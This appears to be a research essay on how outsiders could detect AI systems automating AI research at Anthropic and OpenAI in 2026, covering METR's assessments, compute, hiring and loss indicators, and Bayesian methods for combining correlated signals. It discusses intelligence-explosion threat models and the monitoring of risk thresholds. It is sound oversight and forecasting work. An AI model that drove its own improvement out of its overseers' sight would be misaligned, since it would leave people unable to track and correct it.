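Some of the inside evidence is poor. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable model, automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR reviewed the argument in May and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

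One problem was the small number of respondents. A later Anthropic survey about a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, illustrates this. METR (2026) noted in July that 4 of the 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months' work on the surrounding tools. If those 18 were a random sample of research staff, the true share could be anywhere from about 6% to 48%.

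METR also objected to the February survey's framing and coarse questions. For example, a yes-or-no question about replacing a researcher cannot detect AI going from doing a tenth of the job to half of it. METR's earlier research had shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters more when few people answer.

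METR also found a gap in the reasoning: Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating all of it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in key fields and nobody had publicly reported the model automating one. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. Outside evidence thus helped to settle a question that the staff survey could not, though it was an easy question about a model well short of full automation.

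Research output is hard to estimate from the amount of code written. Thomas Kwa of METR argued that an eightfold rise in code implies that coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's output. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion. Anthropic staff answered informal polls in October with emoji reactions on Slack, and said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

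The most careful inside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and studying data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. METR neither requested nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

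Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher told them that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

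The restriction to "well-specified" tasks matters because a task with a clear right answer is easier to automate than most research. METR's *Notes* record its March 2026 finding that the people who maintain software projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark. The news agency AP (2026) left out the restriction when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

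Readers cannot check most of this assessment. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that redactions had happened and whether they mattered. The assessment is much better evidence than a company's own press release, but the 80% estimate in particular rests on material that only the two organisations have seen.

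Even with that access, people disagreed about whether Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, the evaluators thought it plausible that the models of July 15 had crossed it. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Outsiders working from job adverts and satellite images are unlikely to do better.

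### What was visible from outside

Spending on computing rose sharply. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $6.8 billion on computing in 2025 and nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At that rate, a full year would cost about $40 billion, or six times the 2025 total. But Todd estimated that Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year, so ordinary growth is more than enough to explain the rise.

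The agents themselves probably used too little computing for an outsider to notice by watching rate limits or electricity use. If OpenAI has 2,000 people in research and each uses an average of $5,000 worth of agents on each of 250 working days, the total is $2.5 billion a year at list prices, or about 6% of its annualized revenue of over $40 billion. Revenue that triples in a year grows by that much in about three weeks. The headcount and the average are assumptions, but even if the true total were three times as high, it would equal only about two months of growth at that rate.

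On August 7, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and restricted it to more secure research environments. Over the next week, the number of chips working on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work (training by trial and error) that OpenAI analysed. The number working on other classes of model rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Total chip use for this work barely changed, so data on power use would have shown almost no sign of the sharp shift in what OpenAI was researching.

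Hiring is harder to judge because the public counts are snapshots. Denain and Hutcheson counted job postings in early March 2026, when Anthropic was doing about 1% of its research with only high-level supervision, and found that 12% of openings were for research. That figure could serve as a baseline. Someone could use Epoch AI's daily archive of postings at Anthropic and OpenAI to repeat the count for August, when Anthropic was doing 26% of its research with only high-level supervision. The METR interviews suggest that Anthropic was adding research staff as it automated, which fits the prediction that headcount rises as long as people remain the bottleneck.

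The useful financial signal was Anthropic's statement about the threshold, which it made because it had to describe its business and risks to investors before selling shares to the public. Using the statement required no estimation. The size of fundraising rounds provided little evidence about automation. Companies make this kind of disclosure only when they decide to go public, and Anthropic had done so by the time METR's assessment was about to appear.

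The price of computing was a more ambiguous signal. Writing soon after Anthropic announced Mythos, Todd noted that computing prices might be rising. Better algorithms could cause this by making each chip more valuable faster than factories could supply new ones, but so could rising customer demand. He thought that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

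Releases were unevenly spaced before AI did much research, so an alarm based on release dates would have gone off early. Epoch AI's list of record-setting models shows OpenAI's o1-mini on September 12, 2024, its o1 on December 17, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 31, 2025, and OpenAI's o3 on April 16, with gaps of 96, 104 and 16 days. The 16-day gap came from two companies launching close together, at a time when Claude was writing only a small fraction of Anthropic's code.

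By 2026 release dates had a worse problem, because they missed important models that AI companies were already using internally. Anthropic staff, for example, had Mythos Preview before the public did. METR therefore dated each model from the day most employees could use it. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), one could argue from public models alone that progress had jumped once, at Mythos, and then continued at its old rate. Adding the unreleased models made a lasting acceleration much more plausible, and the estimated speed-up rose from about 1.7 to 1.9.

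Counting research papers would have helped little, since automation could push the number either way. Changes in what the companies published were more informative. OpenAI released measurements of its own automation in September and November. Anthropic described its automated engineering in the summer and gave METR access for eleven weeks. Then both companies' chief scientists published internal data on training. An outsider could have noticed that the companies had started to consider research automation worth measuring. But that is evidence about their priorities, and it depends entirely on their willingness to disclose it.

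No indicator of spending, hiring or capital clearly moved beyond what ordinary growth would explain. Outsiders who made careful estimates from such material tended to estimate too low. Shortly before the Mythos announcement, *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The top of that range is at the edge of what METR would have found unsurprising.

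### Why the measures of progress disagreed

One way outsiders can check whether AI models are improving faster is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates by combining the results of 37 benchmarks into one score. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Since then, the best score has risen at a steady 14 points a year. Non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year. As of August 2026, the rise in the best score had not sped up.

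In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and checked which best predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, but reasoning models were driving it. Anyone using this result as an alarm for research automation would have been right about the acceleration but wrong about its cause, because the faster trend began with a new way of training models, when AI still did little of the research.

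Anthropic's version of the index, AECI, includes its unreleased models. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

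The public and private trends can both be accurate, because Epoch AI tracks the best model from any company and AECI tracks one company. Suppose the industry's best score rises by 14 points a year, and a company that starts 7 points behind catches up in a year. Its own models have gained 21 points, so its progress looks 1.5 times as fast as the industry's, although the industry's trend has not changed. METR found something similar when it included models from every developer, and the speed-up fell to 1.4. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look steeper.

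The 1.4 figure is probably the better guide to the industry as a whole, and the 1.9 figure to Anthropic. An early warning based only on the industry's best public score would have missed most of what METR saw.

In late November a different measure, pretraining loss, pointed to a much larger change. Pretraining is the first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict the next fragment of text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of its pretraining loss and proposed that companies use the measure to compare their models and agree on safety standards. Pachocki acknowledged that the data shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands.

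In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed, for METR, the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same text from OpenAI's own code. They fitted two straight lines and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, the yearly fall in perplexity, a related measure of a model's uncertainty about the next fragment of text, went from about 2% to about 14%. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of a model and its training, would have predicted a slowdown, because each further cut in loss takes more computing than the last.

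The LessWrong user gw (2026) offered a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. In gw's account, a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, applied two years of human research at once, and OpenAI then had spare chips for larger runs. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has said something similar. According to The Decoder, he described GPT-5.5 as the result of a two-year research effort.

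By a rough calculation, a backlog could account for much of the sevenfold jump, but something else, perhaps the spare chips, has to explain the rest. Loss would have fallen by 0.044 in two stalled years at the old rate, and by about 0.117 in the nine months from February to November at the new one. Spread over the whole two and three-quarter years, the combined fall is about 0.059 a year, or 2.7 times the old rate. The calculation is crude because the old rate is itself an average that includes the stalled years. gw presents the backlog as the hypothesis to beat without claiming it is definitely true, which seems fair.

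Loss is also a partial measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, released the company's own loss curve on December 4 and praised loss as a research tool, but pointed out that it leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, where models learn to solve science problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. At 14 points a year, the difference is more than a year and a half of progress that did not show up in the loss.

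Loss can mislead in the other direction too, since it broke from its trend in 2026 while ECI did not. METR proposed an explanation on December 5, which the Swedish technology site Techkoll summarised in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models differ in how much they benefit from writing more before they answer, so if a new model predicts text much better but gains less from long reasoning, its benchmark score may rise by only the usual amount. METR calls this a hypothesis and says the note received less review than its usual research.

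Both measures could become less useful as models improve. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November survey of public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. An outsider in early December 2026 had three indicators, two of them from inside the companies: a public index showing no speed-up, a company's index showing a doubling with wide error bars, and loss data showing a sevenfold change with a plausible innocent explanation.

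### Naam's sceptical reading

The best-known sceptical account from this period, Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), appeared on September 27, before most of this evidence. Naam, a technology writer, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but argues that the feedback loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He reasons that ideas get harder to find, so keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources, and better AI may be needed just to stop progress from slowing. He also saw no sign of acceleration in the data. He expects AI to improve very fast by the standards of other technologies, says he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it, and asks for better data.

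Naam was right that the public data showed no speed-up in September, when Epoch AI's index was still rising in a straight line. The best answer to him came in November from Cotra, although she was writing about METR's assessment of Anthropic and not replying to him. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. She argued that if METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast, mainly because of AI, then AI is already contributing much more to its own improvement than the public data suggested.

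Cotra works out how much AI must be helping researchers for the overall pace of AI progress to double. Models improve through more training compute and better algorithms, so if only algorithmic progress speeds up, it must more than double to double the total. For example, suppose compute and algorithms each normally add half a unit of progress a year. If compute still adds half a unit, algorithms must add one and a half, three times their old rate, to bring the total to two. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

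Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, which means labour has to increase by the square of the increase in algorithmic progress, or roughly four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed keeps rising. She estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that it takes about ten times as much effective research labour, and notes that Anthropic's staff reported a figure of about 12.

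The agreement between 10 and 12 is weaker support than it looks, because the staff figure comes from the Slack polls and Cotra's depends on labour and experiments mattering equally. If labour counted for only a third, it would have to increase by the cube of the speed-up in progress, or between 8 and 27 times, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. With that allowance, a twelvefold gain might be too small to double progress. Either the acceleration would then have to be smaller than METR thinks, or something other than AI would have to explain more of it.

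Cotra's answer undermines Naam's claim that there was no acceleration more than his claim that the loop is too weak. Progress can double in speed without feeding on itself, and she accepts his point that ideas get harder to find, which is why her estimate of the labour needed keeps growing. They disagree about whether AI will improve quickly enough to outpace that growth. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a gain of 9% per point of capability, where the loop needs 15%. This implies that the loop would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger, compared with Naam's five to ten. The two calculations may define the loop slightly differently, but such a large disagreement suggests that nobody outside the companies can yet measure it well.

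METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. If Naam is right about the loop, progress at Anthropic should settle near its new pace or slow again as the easy improvements run out. If acceleration compounds, as Cotra fears, the pace should keep climbing through 2027. The index may not distinguish these outcomes for some time, because a rise from 2 to 2.5 times the old rate would be an enormous change inside the company but would still fit within METR's current confidence interval.

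## How can weak indicators be combined into one estimate?

Suppose that in one quarter a company's power use, chip purchases and spending all rise faster than usual, while it advertises for fewer researchers. None of these changes would be convincing alone. An analyst can use Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, to work out how far each should move the estimate and how much to discount them when they share a cause.

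### Odds and likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule is simplest with odds. A probability of 8% means 8 chances for and 92 against, so the odds are 8 ÷ 92, or about 0.087. A new reading changes them like this:

*odds after the reading = odds before the reading × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a reading is if the event is happening than if it is not. Suppose research staff fall while revenue grows in 30% of the quarters in which AI has taken over a company's research, and in 10% of all other quarters. The likelihood ratio is then 3. Multiplying odds of 0.087 by 3 gives 0.26, a probability of about 21%. If this pattern were equally common in both cases, the ratio would be 1 and observing it should not change the estimate.

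The 10% in this example matters as much as the 30%. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on how generative AI produces false positives in science, describes what happens when a result becomes more likely to appear even if the claim behind it is false. Once the result is as likely to appear when the claim is false as when it is true, no number of such results adds evidence. Something similar has happened to power use. A company that doubled its electricity consumption in a year would have stood out in 2015, but a popular AI company may now double its consumption just by serving its customers.

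Analysts can combine several readings by multiplying their likelihood ratios or, equivalently, by adding the logarithms. The mathematician I. J. Good called the logarithm of a likelihood ratio the "weight of evidence". These weights put very different kinds of evidence on one scale. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026), for example, uses this method to model how an AI credibility label, a person's own impression and other people's earlier verdicts affect that person's belief in an online post.

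But the weights can be added only if the readings are independent once we know whether the event is happening. Two readings are not independent in this sense if one tends to be high when the other is, even in quarters when the event isn't happening.

### A starting probability

The rule also needs a starting probability. In May 2026 Clark put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. A 60% chance over those nearly eleven quarters works out at roughly 8% per quarter, since a 92% chance of getting through each quarter without the event gives about a 41% chance of getting through them all, close to the required 40%. Dividing 60% by eleven gives about 5.5%, which is too low because each quarter's chance applies only if the event has not happened yet.

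That is the low end of what Clark believes, and Clark did not expect the event in 2026. If the whole 60% falls in 2027 and 2028, the chance is about 11% in each of those eight quarters, given that the event has not already happened. Clark also defines the event as the arrival of a system that could plausibly build its own successor. A company might have such a system for a while before relying on it, and the external indicators would respond only once it did.

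Sceptics start with a much lower probability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047. Assuming the same chance each quarter for 24 years, that is about 0.7% a quarter. In January 2023, Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with strong records on public platforms, gave about a 28% chance of artificial general intelligence or similarly transformative AI by 2030, or roughly 1% a quarter. Both forecasts concern broader events than Clark's and predate the coding agents of 2025 and 2026, so a sceptic might start somewhat higher today. Even so, 1% and 8% a quarter are reasonable starting points for the calculation.

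### An invented example with six indicators

This example uses made-up numbers to show the method. An analyst follows six indicators of one company and scores each in standard deviations, a measure of how much it normally varies from quarter to quarter. A score of zero is usual when AI has not taken over the research, and a positive score points towards automation. If AI has taken over, each score rises by an average of *d* = 0.8 standard deviations. Any two indicators have a correlation of *r* = 0.4, on a scale where 0 means they vary separately and 1 means they always move together.

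A shift of 0.8 is useful but far from decisive. An indicator would score +1 or higher in about 42% of quarters if the event were happening and about 16% if it were not. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a score of exactly +1 has a likelihood ratio of 1.6, which would raise an estimated probability of 8% to about 12%.

For all six together, the formula is:

*log likelihood ratio = [d × (sum of readings) − 6d²/2] ÷ (1 + 5r)*

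Suppose all six indicators read +1. Their sum is 6, and multiplying it by 0.8 gives 4.8. Subtracting the next term, 6 × 0.64 ÷ 2 = 1.92, leaves a numerator of 2.88. The denominator is 1 + 5 × 0.4 = 3, so the log likelihood ratio is 0.96 and the likelihood ratio is about 2.6. This raises the odds from 0.087 to 0.227, and the probability from 8% to about 19%.

If the indicators had been independent, the denominator would have been 1, the likelihood ratio nearly 18, and the final probability about 61%. An analyst who overlooked the correlation would therefore conclude that AI had probably taken over the company's research, when the same readings justify a probability below 20%.

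The denominator corrects for double counting. If the correlation were 1, each indicator would be a copy of the others, and the denominator would equal 6, so the six indicators would count as one. The numerator can lower the estimate as well as raise it. Six readings of zero would cut the estimate from 8% to about 4%. It stays the same only if the readings average +0.4, halfway between what the analyst expects with and without the event.

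The table gives the final probability after six readings of +1, for different starting points and correlations.

| Starting probability | Independent (r = 0) | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (a sceptic) | 15% | 4% | 3% | 2% |
| 8% (Clark's forecast, spread evenly) | 61% | 27% | 19% | 14% |
| 11% (Clark's forecast, 2027 and 2028 only) | 69% | 34% | 24% | 19% |

At a correlation of 0.4, the sceptic and the believer both multiply their odds by 2.6, which raises the sceptic's probability to 3% and the believer's to 19%. Evidence this weak cannot bring people into agreement when they began with very different views.

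The combined estimate may still be useful. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which considers how governments could enforce limits on AI research, points out that weak or unreliable signals can help prompt further investigation. A rise in the estimate from 8% to 19% might be a good reason to ask the company some questions, though it would be a poor reason to shut down a project.

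### Why more indicators stop helping

An analyst with six weak indicators will naturally want to find more. How much this helps depends on the correlation. The combined strength of *k* indicators, measured in the same units as *d*, is:

*combined strength = d × √(k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r))*

| Number of indicators | Combined strength if independent | Combined strength if r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
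| 2 | 1.13 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 1.96 | 1.13 |
| 20 | 3.58 | 1.22 |
| No limit | No limit | 1.26 |

With a correlation of 0.4, the six indicators in the example have exactly the same combined strength as two independent ones. Adding fourteen more barely helps, and no number of indicators can raise the combined strength above *d* ÷ √*r*, which is 1.26 here.

Neuroscientists found the same limit when studying how the brain combines signals from many nerve cells. A single cell can often detect a faint stimulus about as well as the whole visual system, according to *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information*. One explanation is that the cells' errors are correlated, so pooling thousands of cells cannot average them out as it would independent errors. *Integration of cortical population signals for visual perception* measures the strength of a pool of neurons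 with a formula algebraically equivalent to the one above.

### Growth as the common cause

An AI company's indicators probably move together mainly because growth raises most of them, whether or not AI does the research. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how strongly growth links these indicators, so the 0.4 in the example is a guess.

The methods outsiders use to estimate indicators can also link them. Epoch AI's chip counts rest partly on its power estimates, so an error in the power estimates also causes an error in the chip counts. Treating the two as separate evidence would partly count the same measurement twice.

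The best remedy is to measure growth itself. For the six readings of +1, suppose that growth explains all of the correlation and that the analyst can observe it accurately. If the company grew one standard deviation faster than usual that quarter, growth alone would have raised each indicator by about 0.63. The remaining 0.37 is slightly below the 0.4 at which the evidence is neutral, so the estimate falls from 8% to about 6%. If growth was ordinary, it explains none of the rise, so the six readings are nearly independent pieces of evidence and the estimate rises to about 91%.

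The same readings can therefore be very weak or very strong evidence of automation, depending on a seventh number, revenue growth. Real cases would be less clear, because outsiders have only rough revenue figures, growth is not the only shared cause of the readings, and automation may itself speed up growth by producing better products. If it does, subtracting growth would also remove some of the signal.

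Another remedy is to choose indicators whose scores growth pushes in opposite directions. Growth tends to increase both chip purchases and research staff, whereas full automation should increase chips and reduce staff. If the analyst scores a fall in staff as positive, growth raises the chip score and lowers the staff score, so the two scores become negatively correlated. With a correlation of −0.4, these two indicators have a combined strength of 1.46, more than the six in the example or any number of indicators with a correlation of +0.4. If both scores are +1, they raise the probability from 8% to about 30%.

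Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend using their measures in combination because different measures can make up for each other's weaknesses. The arithmetic supports this when the weaknesses differ. Pairing chips with staff has its own weakness, since research staff may keep growing until automation is nearly complete. The pair would therefore work better for detecting Clark's event than for detecting the heavy but partial automation of 2026.

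Some evidence, such as interviews, depends little on a company's growth. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists interviews with researchers and the people close to them among the methods that states might use. A researcher who describes how the work has changed could be mistaken or lying, but the error would have little to do with how fast the company is growing. One such source could therefore improve the estimate more than ten additional totals that all rise with growth.

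### Nowcasting

The six-indicator example assumes that all of a quarter's readings arrive together, but in practice they arrive at different times. Epoch AI's archive of job postings grows daily, test scores come out with each new model, and companies that publish accounts do so weeks after the quarter ends.

The readings are also correlated from one quarter to the next. An analyst who ended a quarter at 19% would start the next one at about 25%, because the event may have happened already or may happen in the new quarter. But treating the new readings as independent evidence would be a mistake. If power use was unusually high in March because a new building had opened, it will still be high in June for the same reason.

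Central banks face both problems. The US government publishes its first estimate of a quarter's economic output about a month after the quarter ends, but a bank setting interest rates wants to know how the economy is doing now. Meanwhile, it receives business survey results and data on factory output, retail sales and employment on different days. *Nowcasting* means estimating the present from partial data of this kind.

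Central banks often combine indicators with a *dynamic factor model*, which assumes that a few hidden factors drive most of the movement in a large set of published series. Each series depends on the factors to some degree and also has its own noise, and each factor's value this month depends partly on its value last month.

At each step, the model uses its current estimate of the factors to forecast every figure due for release. When a figure comes out, the model adjusts its estimate by a fraction of the difference between the figure and the forecast. The fraction is large for series that have followed the factors closely in the past and small for noisy ones. Suppose the model forecast 10% growth in a company's chip purchases and they grew by 18%. If the fraction is a quarter, the estimate of underlying growth rises by two percentage points. Weak job postings the following week might then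 lower it by half a point. The model skips any series that has not come out yet.

Applied to AI companies without changes, such a model would probably measure company growth, since growth best explains why power, chips, hiring and revenue move together. A central bank wants to measure the shared movement in its data because that movement is the business cycle, but someone looking for research automation wants to remove the shared growth and examine what is left. The model would need at least two factors, one for growth and one for automation, along with assumptions to tell them apart. One assumption might be that only automation raises a company's internal use of computing relative to its customers' use, but outsiders can barely observe that split.

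The model's estimates also need to be checked against a reliable measure. A central bank can measure the error in its nowcast once the official output figure is published, but research automation has no official figure. The nearest substitutes are the numbers that companies choose to release, such as Anthropic's figures for research done with only high-level supervision. A few data points from one company over five months are not enough to fit a model with two hidden factors.

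Nowcasting is the better method when an analyst has many numerical series, several years of history and a quantity that changes gradually. It is better suited to estimating how much research a company has automated than to detecting whether a feedback loop has begun. RAND's report predicts that forecasting will move toward nowcasting if advanced AI is only months or a few years away. It describes a portfolio of statistical models that take in frequent, mixed signals, such as spending on computing, hiring plans and test scores, with human analysts adjusting the results. But it proposes that AI companies run these models, because they hold the most informative data, and it calls outsiders' attempts to infer automation from indirect signals "far less reliable".

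### Pooling forecasters

Much of the useful evidence from 2026, such as Anthropic's statement to investors about its acceleration threshold, did not come as a series of numbers. An analyst can ask several people to judge what such a statement implies and give a probability, then combine their answers.

Different ways of combining the same forecasts can give very different estimates. Suppose five forecasters give 1%, 5%, 8%, 15% and 60%. The simple average is about 18%, mostly because of the 60%. Samotsvety drops the extreme answers and takes the geometric mean of the remaining odds, which amounts to averaging their logarithms. Here, that means dropping the 1% and the 60%, which gives about 8.5%. This protects the estimate from one eccentric forecaster, but it also discards the 60% forecast, whose author may have had inside information.

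Averaging also assumes that the forecasters have mostly seen the same evidence. If three forecasters all moved from 8% to 20% after reading the same satellite report, the pooled estimate should be 20%. If each had seen a separate, independent clue, Bayes' rule would multiply their three likelihood ratios, giving about 67%. Most groups fall in between, like the two voters in *Impact of correlated information on pioneering decisions* who see some of the same news coverage but read different opinion pieces. Outsiders who follow AI research mostly read the same few sources, including Epoch AI and METR, so their pooled estimate should probably stay close to the average.

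Forecasters have an advantage over the six-indicator formula because an analyst can check their records. A tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015 showed that tracking accuracy can identify people who forecast much better than others. RAND proposes tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, so that results arrive soon enough to show which forecasters to trust. A suitable question might be whether Anthropic will report more than half of its research work at level four or above by the end of 2027.

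Forecasters with good records in other fields may not predict AI progress well. In an experiment that ran from 2021 to 2023, both AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records on general questions, underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. The superforecasters missed by the widest margin and were still too low in the second year, although machine-learning researchers had improved by then. Giving superforecasters extra weight because of their records in politics would have made the pooled estimate worse.

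AI models may soon make forecasts cheap. RAND cites an extrapolation in which language models match superforecasters on a broad set of questions in about late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. But copies of one model would share nearly all their errors, so asking a hundred would be little better than asking one.

Pooling forecasters' probabilities is the better method when the evidence is varied, partly verbal and too new to have a history. It can also be combined with the other methods by showing forecasters the output of a formula or a nowcast before they give their own probabilities.

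### No past cases

Each of these methods needs numbers that nobody can estimate properly, because AI has never taken over a company's research completely. The *d* of 0.8 in the example is meant to be the average shift in an indicator when the event is happening, so measuring it would require data from quarters in which the event was happening. RAND lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's basic weaknesses. It also cites a review of 95 predictions of when advanced AI would arrive, which found that experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed.

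The denominator of the likelihood ratio is easier to estimate than the numerator because it depends on how the indicators behave when the event is not happening, and every quarter so far is an example. But there are few such quarters. If two indicators showed a correlation of 0.4 over the twelve quarters from 2023 to 2025, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.8. Some companies were also tripling their revenue annually in those years, which will not last forever, and the correlations may not hold when growth slows.

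An analyst can estimate the top half of the ratio by looking at milder cases of automation. Heavy automation arrived at Anthropic and OpenAI during 2026 without a clear effect on spending or hiring, which suggests a *d* well below 0.8, at least for this kind of automation. With a *d* of 0.2, six readings of +1 would raise 8% to only about 11%. Full automation might shift the indicators much more, since a company that no longer needs researchers can change its budget in ways that a company with busier researchers cannot. But the 2026 data cannot confirm this argument about how companies would behave.

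The remaining option is to ask experts how often they would expect each reading in a world where AI had taken over the research and in one where it had not, then repeat the calculation across the whole range of their answers. The result would be a range, such as 9% to 35%, which is less satisfying than a single number but shows how uncertain the estimate is. RAND argues that combining several imperfect signals matters more than finding one definitive measure. That is sound advice as long as analysts don't treat agreement among the signals as a measure of their reliability.

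### Evidence that both sides can absorb

So far the difficulty has been a shortage of data, but more data may not settle a workshop dispute that Toner and colleagues describe. One camp expected rapid progress towards extremely capable AI. The other expected progress to plateau while people were still better at some important things. Each camp could dismiss contrary evidence as temporary.

The growing share of research tasks that AI can do has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because both the rapid-progress camp and the plateau camp would have expected it. The rapid-progress camp sees a process that speeds itself up, since each automated task helps to automate the next. The plateau camp replies that the automated tasks are unusually easy to define, describe and check, so fast progress on them only means that AI will reach the next obstacle sooner. If no obstacle has appeared, that may be because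 none exists or because AI has not reached it yet.

Clark bases a forecast on a "mosaic" of public results, accepting that each benchmark has flaws and relying on the overall trend. The best score on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce published research, it rose from about 21.5% to 95.5% in fifteen months. But both tests have answers that a computer can check. If the plateau camp is right that this makes a task easy to automate, the results in the mosaic are correlated in the same way as the six indicators, and adding more of them helps less than it seems to.

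Clark also accepts that AI cannot yet produce radically new ideas. But Clark thinks most progress comes from scaling a system up, finding what breaks and fixing it, so AI may be able to automate its own development without such ideas. This may well be right, and it means that a lack of original ideas would be only weak evidence against the forecast.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) found a similar divide among 25 researchers interviewed in August and September 2025. Those at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers have watched several generations of models overcome supposed limits, but people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, and investors reward optimism. Academic culture,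 in turn, rewards criticism. The 25 interviewees came from 182 people invited and were not a random sample, so the size of the divide is uncertain.

Field and colleagues also asked what would change people's minds. The most common answer was better AI coding, but this has turned out to be a poor test. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, and that did not persuade sceptics such as Naam. Other answers and some of the indicators that Toner and colleagues propose should better distinguish between the camps' views.

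| Observation | If progress is heading for an explosion | If it is heading for a plateau | Could outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How quickly AI moves from engineering to running experiments, proposing them and setting research strategy | Each step takes about as long as the last, or less | A long stall before proposing experiments or setting strategy | Partly; in January 2026 Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the last two steps |
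| Whether AI can judge research ideas in a field it did not train on | Scores rise steadily | Scores stay low while coding improves | Yes, with a new test |
| Whether AI invents a training method that works on a fairly large model | Happens, then happens often | Rare, or only small adjustments to known methods | Only if the company says who invented it |
| Whether people keep having to take on new kinds of research work | Less and less | Yes, after each round of automation | Partly, through job adverts |
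| How much computing goes to experiments that AI designed | Grows until it exceeds the share for human-designed experiments | Levels off | No |

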